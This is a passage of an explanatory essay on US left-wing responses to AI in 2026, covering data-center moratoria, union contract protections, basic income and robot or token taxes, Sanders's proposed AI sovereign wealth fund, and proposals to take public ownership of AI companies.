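Some on the left have a different complaint. Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026) calls blocking data centers a "tempting shortcut" and argues that the real challenge is to build democratic oversight of how AI develops. An interview in The New Republic treats the opposition as an exercise of democracy and notes its spread to cities, including Seattle, a technology hub that issued a moratorium. Ball's position is compatible with both views because she wants resistance now and a framework later, but only the resistance has made much progress.

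### The Democrats who might run in 2028

Democrats who might run for president were still far from sharing Ball's framework in late summer. In August, Axios asked nearly 20 of them whether they supported Sanders's further call for AI executives to "stop building machines that humans cannot control." None embraced it, and about half, including Kamala Harris, Gavin Newsom and Pete Buttigieg, didn't respond. Rahm Emanuel, the former mayor of Chicago, came nearest to criticizing it, saying, "A pause is fine — but then what?" His question is much like the one Ball put to the left in May, though he is well to her right and his own answer was mostly about energy.

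Ocasio-Cortez and Representative Ro Khanna of California were the only two who had expressed support for a data center pause. Khanna had previously wanted to steer AI without a moratorium. He now backs a pause in Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin, three states that usually decide presidential elections. He says developers have forced data centers on communities there. His reason is local consent, so his position is narrower than the Sanders bill.

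Candidates in the 2026 midterms, including some Republicans, moved faster. Mike Rogers, the Republican Senate nominee in Michigan, backed a one-year moratorium on data centers. CSIS's *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face, Kimi K3's "DeepSeek Moment"* notes that New York's Democratic governor, Kathy Hochul, paused data center permits by executive order. Adam Carlson, a progressive pollster, told Axios that Vice President JD Vance could endorse a moratorium before most leading Democrats did. If he did, Ball would get more resistance to data centers, but possibly from a politician with no interest in her social contract.

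Some AI executives say they would also accept delay, on conditions. Senator Bernie Sanders's office cites two of them. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, said in January that he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were pausing too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February that he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did the same. In August, Altman announced that OpenAI had temporarily paused some of its training, according to Axios. Ball does not appear to have commented on these statements, or to have said since June which Democrat she would trust with AI in 2028. Conditions like Hassabis's let each company continue until its rivals stop, so the left can't count on the companies for the delay Ball wants.

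## Unions, redistribution and public ownership

On April 6, 2026, at a live event in Brooklyn with the sociologist Vivek Chibber and the historian Matt Karp, Ball gave her fullest account of what workers should demand (transcribed in Confronting Capitalism's *Which Way Forward for the Left?*). She called herself "a bit of an AI doomer", meaning she believes AI executives when they say they are coming for everybody's jobs. She said the left's program has to come down to "who owns this technology."

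Ball didn't say who should own it or how they would get it. She suggested looking at "automated luxury communism", the idea that machines should do the work and everyone should share what they produce, and she praised the thinking of Saikat Chakrabarti, Ocasio-Cortez's former chief of staff. Nearly all the detailed proposals come from other people.

### Unions first, or power first?

In Jacobin's *Can Class Politics Win Again?*, the event's hosts called rebuilding labor the precondition for any serious democratic renewal. Chibber supported this with the example of the New Deal, which he said lasted partly because unions were so strong in the Midwest and the East that even Republicans there had to cooperate with labor. He put union membership in those regions above 70% of workers, well above the usual estimates for any state, though unions were certainly strong there. He thinks leftists who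 win office without organized workers behind them will drift toward business, because business has the power.

Ball said organizing is so hard under the present rules that unions won't grow much until someone in power fundamentally changes how people join them. Karp said they needed union growth and new rules at the same time, and Ball agreed.

This is the clearest labor demand Ball herself has made, though she didn't name a bill. Chibber's own numbers support her case. He said about 120,000 workers voted in union elections the previous year, and that a million, about eight times as many, would have to vote each year just to keep membership at its current share of the workforce. Karp put that share at 6% in the private sector. The 1930s suggest that Karp was right about needing both, since large strikes in 1934 came before the federal law that protected organizing, and unions grew fastest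 after it.

Ball also wants the left to count more office workers as working class. She cited *Mutiny*, a book by the journalist Noam Scheiber about indebted graduates who ended up making coffee and then led union drives at companies such as Starbucks. Chibber welcomed such people but didn't want them setting the agenda, because he thinks professionals have usually been the more hesitant part of the labor movement.

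AI could weaken unions just as Ball hopes to revive them. She said employers keep workers only because somebody has to do the labor. Strikes work because employers need that labor, so a company that can run on AI for a month has much less to fear from a strike.

### What a contract can do about AI

A union can ask the employer to notify workers before it brings in an AI system and to give them a say in how managers use it. It can also ask for limits on replacement, such as a ban on AI layoffs during the contract or a rule that a person must do certain tasks. Notice by itself mostly gives people time to look for another job. A company bound by a no-layoff clause couldn't do what Block did without reopening the contract.

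The actors' union SAG-AFTRA won some protection in the video game contract that its members ratified in July 2025, after a strike of almost 11 months. Game companies need a performer's consent to make a digital replica of their voice or movements, and must disclose how they use the replica. Performers can also suspend their consent to new material during a strike, so companies can't use their replicas to break it. But studios don't have to hire performers just because they control their replicas, and a studio could still write fewer parts for people.

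Ball doesn't appear to have commented on clauses like these. They could protect some people without action from Congress, but only 6% of private-sector workers are union members, so most have no union contract that could include them.

### Is AI the real problem?

Economists at the Economic Policy Institute (2026), a labor-friendly think tank, think that panic about AI distracts from employers' power. They argued in a May webinar that technology mostly affects how fast the economy grows, while laws and institutions determine who gets the growth. America's institutions for sharing growth were weak before AI arrived, so the economists regard AI as one more shock and describe their alarm as "pretty low". They want easier union organizing, better social insurance and low unemployment, which lets workers turn down bad jobs because they can find others.

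This supports Ball on labor law but conflicts with her view that AI requires a new program. She thinks the left's existing demands have become too small. The institute's economists think the country still needs the policies the left already demands, and that politicians are spending too much effort on AI-specific policies.

Ball and the economists disagree mainly about whether employers will continue to need people. Workers have little bargaining power if nobody wants their labor. In the webinar, the economists gave an answer close to Ball's when they discussed what should happen if AI did cause unprecedented job loss. They said the benefits would go to whoever owned the AI, or the businesses it made more productive, so "Ownership has to be redistributed."

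With unemployment still low, the institute's priorities fit the present better. But if AI does make most labor unnecessary, workers who wait for proof will have lost their main source of leverage by the time everyone agrees they need a share of the ownership.

### Health care, cash and a tax on replacing workers

Medicare for All, which Grim apparently raised in February, would give everyone government health insurance. Many Americans get insurance through their jobs, so they can lose their coverage along with their pay when they are laid off. Ball supports the policy, but in April she said it was "not going to cut it". It would pay a laid-off worker's medical bills but wouldn't replace the wages they need for rent.

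Ball said the left also had to talk about universal basic services, meaning essentials that the government provides to everyone, and "universal basic income potentially". A basic income is a regular payment to every person, whether or not they work. She said all of this still needed to be thought through, so a basic income should not be counted among her demands.

Some of the idea's supporters are people Ball would not trust to design it. Semafor reports that Musk wants a "universal high income" paid through federal checks and that Altman endorses something similar, while critics object to the cost. Paying $1,000 a month to 340 million people would cost about $4.1 trillion a year, more than half of what the federal government now spends. The payment would replace only part of a typical office salary.

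Edwards, in *AI anxiety won't be eased by universal basic income*, prefers a new unemployment program that would make losing a job less frightening. Paying $40,000 a year to five million unemployed people would cost $200 billion, about a twentieth of the cost of a basic income. But unemployment benefits usually require a work history, so a typical program would miss graduates who can't find a first job. A basic income would reach them, and nobody would have to prove that AI was to blame.

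Another approach is to tax companies that replace people. In October 2025, Sanders backed a "robot tax" on large corporations in *The Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers*, a report by his minority staff on the Senate HELP Committee. The money would go to workers harmed by AI. The staff also called for a 32-hour week with no loss of pay and for more than doubling union membership. They wanted large corporations to give workers at least 20% of their stock and let them elect at least 45% of the board. Ball doesn't appear to have adopted Sanders's list of demands.

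The report is best known for its warning that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years. The staff got that number by asking ChatGPT to go through the federal government's job descriptions and predict which tasks machines could do. It predicted the loss of 89% of fast-food and counter jobs, 64% of accountants' jobs and 47% of truck drivers' jobs. The staff disclosed this method and wrote that no one knows what will happen. But a chatbot's guess about which tasks a machine could do is poor evidence of how many people employers will dismiss. It leaves out the cost of the machines and any new jobs. The case for giving workers board seats doesn't depend on the number and would have been stronger without it.

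A robot tax also needs a definition of a robot, and Block didn't install a separate machine to replace each of 4,000 workers. Economists at the Economic Policy Institute suggested a "token tax" instead, which would charge for each token, or small chunk of text, that an AI model processes. Token use is easier to measure, but taxing it might not save many jobs. If Exley is right that an AI costing $100 a month can do the work of ten people, a 100% tax would raise the price to $200, and the employer would still save almost all of the ten salaries. A tax high enough to change the employer's decision would make AI too expensive for most other uses.

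### Who would own the AI companies?

Sen. Bernie Sanders's proposed sovereign wealth fund, a publicly owned investment fund, is the most developed answer to Ball's question about ownership, although no endorsement by her has been found. His bill would impose a one-time tax, payable in stock, on AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). The public would then own half of each company. His office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that a 5% annual dividend would pay everyone in America more than $1,000.

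The payment depends heavily on the assumed size of the stake, value of the stock and payout rate. If a company worth $1 trillion pays out 2% of its value a year, or $20 billion, a 50% stake would bring in $10 billion, about $29 for each of 340 million Americans. A 5% stake would bring in $1 billion, or about $3 each. Sanders arrives at more than $1,000 each by assuming $7 trillion of stock and a 5% payout. At 2%, the same fund would pay about $410. Companies that lose money may pay nothing. The fund would then have to sell shares to send out checks, and would lose some of its voting power with each sale.

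Sanders's office compares the plan to the funds in Norway and Alaska, and says that if AI stocks fall, the companies would bear the losses. Taxpayers wouldn't have paid for the shares, but the fund and everyone's dividend would still shrink. Schena (2026), in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*, describes a sovereign wealth fund as one that invests surplus state revenues. Norway spreads its money across thousands of companies in many industries, while Sanders's fund would hold shares in only one, which Ball herself thinks is in a bubble.

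Some on the left want more than half. Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues that executives who predict AI will devastate people's livelihoods can hardly call partial nationalization unfair. Congress isn't close to passing either plan. In *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*, Mollenkamp (2026) wrote in June that Sanders's bill was unlikely to become law under Republicans. If it hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027, Sanders will have to reintroduce it.

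### OpenAI's offer to Trump

Fortune (2026) reports that Altman privately pitched a government stake to administration officials well before Sanders announced his bill on June 2, and that in April he outlined a public wealth fund to give citizens a share of AI's gains. Trump confirmed in June that he was discussing stakes with AI companies. His government already owns shares in chipmakers, miners and quantum computing companies, and Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) attributes his interest to profit rather than populism. By early July the talks concerned a 5% stake in OpenAI but were still very preliminary, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026).

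On Breaking Points in June, one of the hosts, probably Ball, discussed why OpenAI would offer the government shares in itself worth billions of dollars. She said the most straightforward reading was that OpenAI feared the bubble would burst and wanted to guarantee itself a bailout. Jeff Stein, who had broken the story of the talks, had heard this from others but wasn't sure. He said that if OpenAI simply gave the shares away, the government would have invested nothing and would have no money to recover. But he granted that owning part of the company might still make the government more willing to step in.

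Stein thought OpenAI might want protection from regulation instead. If Americans got a payment from AI stock, any rule that hurt the companies would also cut the payment. Enjeti added that the government might ban cheaper Chinese models to protect its investment.

At $3 a person, few voters would fight for a bailout or against a safety rule. Officials would have more reason to, because they could point to a $50 billion stake in a company valued at $1 trillion, and no president would want that stake to become worthless. So the bailout theory is plausible, even though Stein is right about the accounting. Nobody on the show had evidence of what Altman intended.

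### Buying the companies after a crash

Exley wants the government to wait for AI companies to fail and then buy them. He told Breaking Points in May that they sell commodities at prices only a monopoly could justify, and that his demand doom loop would also take away their customers. When they and their data centers fail, he said, the government should refuse to bail them out and instead "take possession" of them by buying them cheaply. He assured Enjeti that he wasn't talking about expropriation, and Enjeti replied that he didn't know why Exley thought he would object.

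Ball called Exley's work extremely important and urged viewers to read his report, but she didn't endorse the buyout. Exley co-founded Justice Democrats, a group that backs left-wing candidates, with Ball's husband, Kyle Kulinski.

The plan has a political advantage over Sanders's, since shareholders who have lost their money have less to defend. But Exley makes it sound too cheap. He said each of Wall Street's banks was worth less than a billion dollars in 2009, when a Brazilian official proposed buying them. Citigroup, one of the worst hit, was worth more than $5 billion at its lowest point, and a buyer would have taken on its enormous debts too. The government could avoid an AI company's debts by buying only its computers and models out of bankruptcy, though many of the engineers might have left by then.

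The security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders have reached a similar position. In June, they agreed with Senator Bernie Sanders about the danger of concentrated power but preferred a different remedy to his fund, in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026). By August, they were arguing for a public takeover if investors turned away, in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026). Neither company had failed by December, so that proposal does not yet apply.

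### What control adds, and who would have it

An ordinary tax would be a simpler way for the government to raise $29 a person, but stock also comes with votes. Shareholders elect the board, which hires the chief executive and decides how much profit to pay out. Under Sanders's bill, a seven-member commission would vote the public's shares to block decisions that hurt Americans. With half the votes, it could try to stop a dangerous release or a deal to sell surveillance tools. A 5% shareholder could object but would usually be outvoted. If the commission delayed a profitable product, though, everyone's dividend would be smaller.

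The economist Dean Baker, who admires Sanders, objected in an interview with The Real News Network that the fund would give Donald Trump control of the public's stake in AI companies. The bill requires the president to choose commissioners from a bipartisan list provided by Congress, subject to Senate confirmation. But Baker thinks recent Supreme Court rulings on presidential power would let Trump pick whomever he liked, regardless of the law. He also worries that a government with money in AI would regulate it badly, and that talk of enormous public wealth feeds the companies' hype.

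His complaint about hype is the weakest of these, since the public would pay nothing for the shares and would lose little if they did poorly. His first objection is serious, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows. If the administration had controlled half of Anthropic's votes in February, it might have used them to overturn the refusal that Ball defended. Exley's buyout has the same weakness, since whoever is president when the companies fail would take charge of them.

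The worker-elected directors in Sanders's 2025 report would spread the power more widely, because no president could appoint them. They would also sit on the boards of companies that use AI, where much of the gain may end up if Ball is right that AI will become a cheap utility. A fund limited to AI companies would probably exclude a payments company like Block. Giving Block's workers 20% of its stock would give them some of what it saves by cutting jobs, but the 4,000 people whose jobs it cut would get none of it unless the law also covered former employees.
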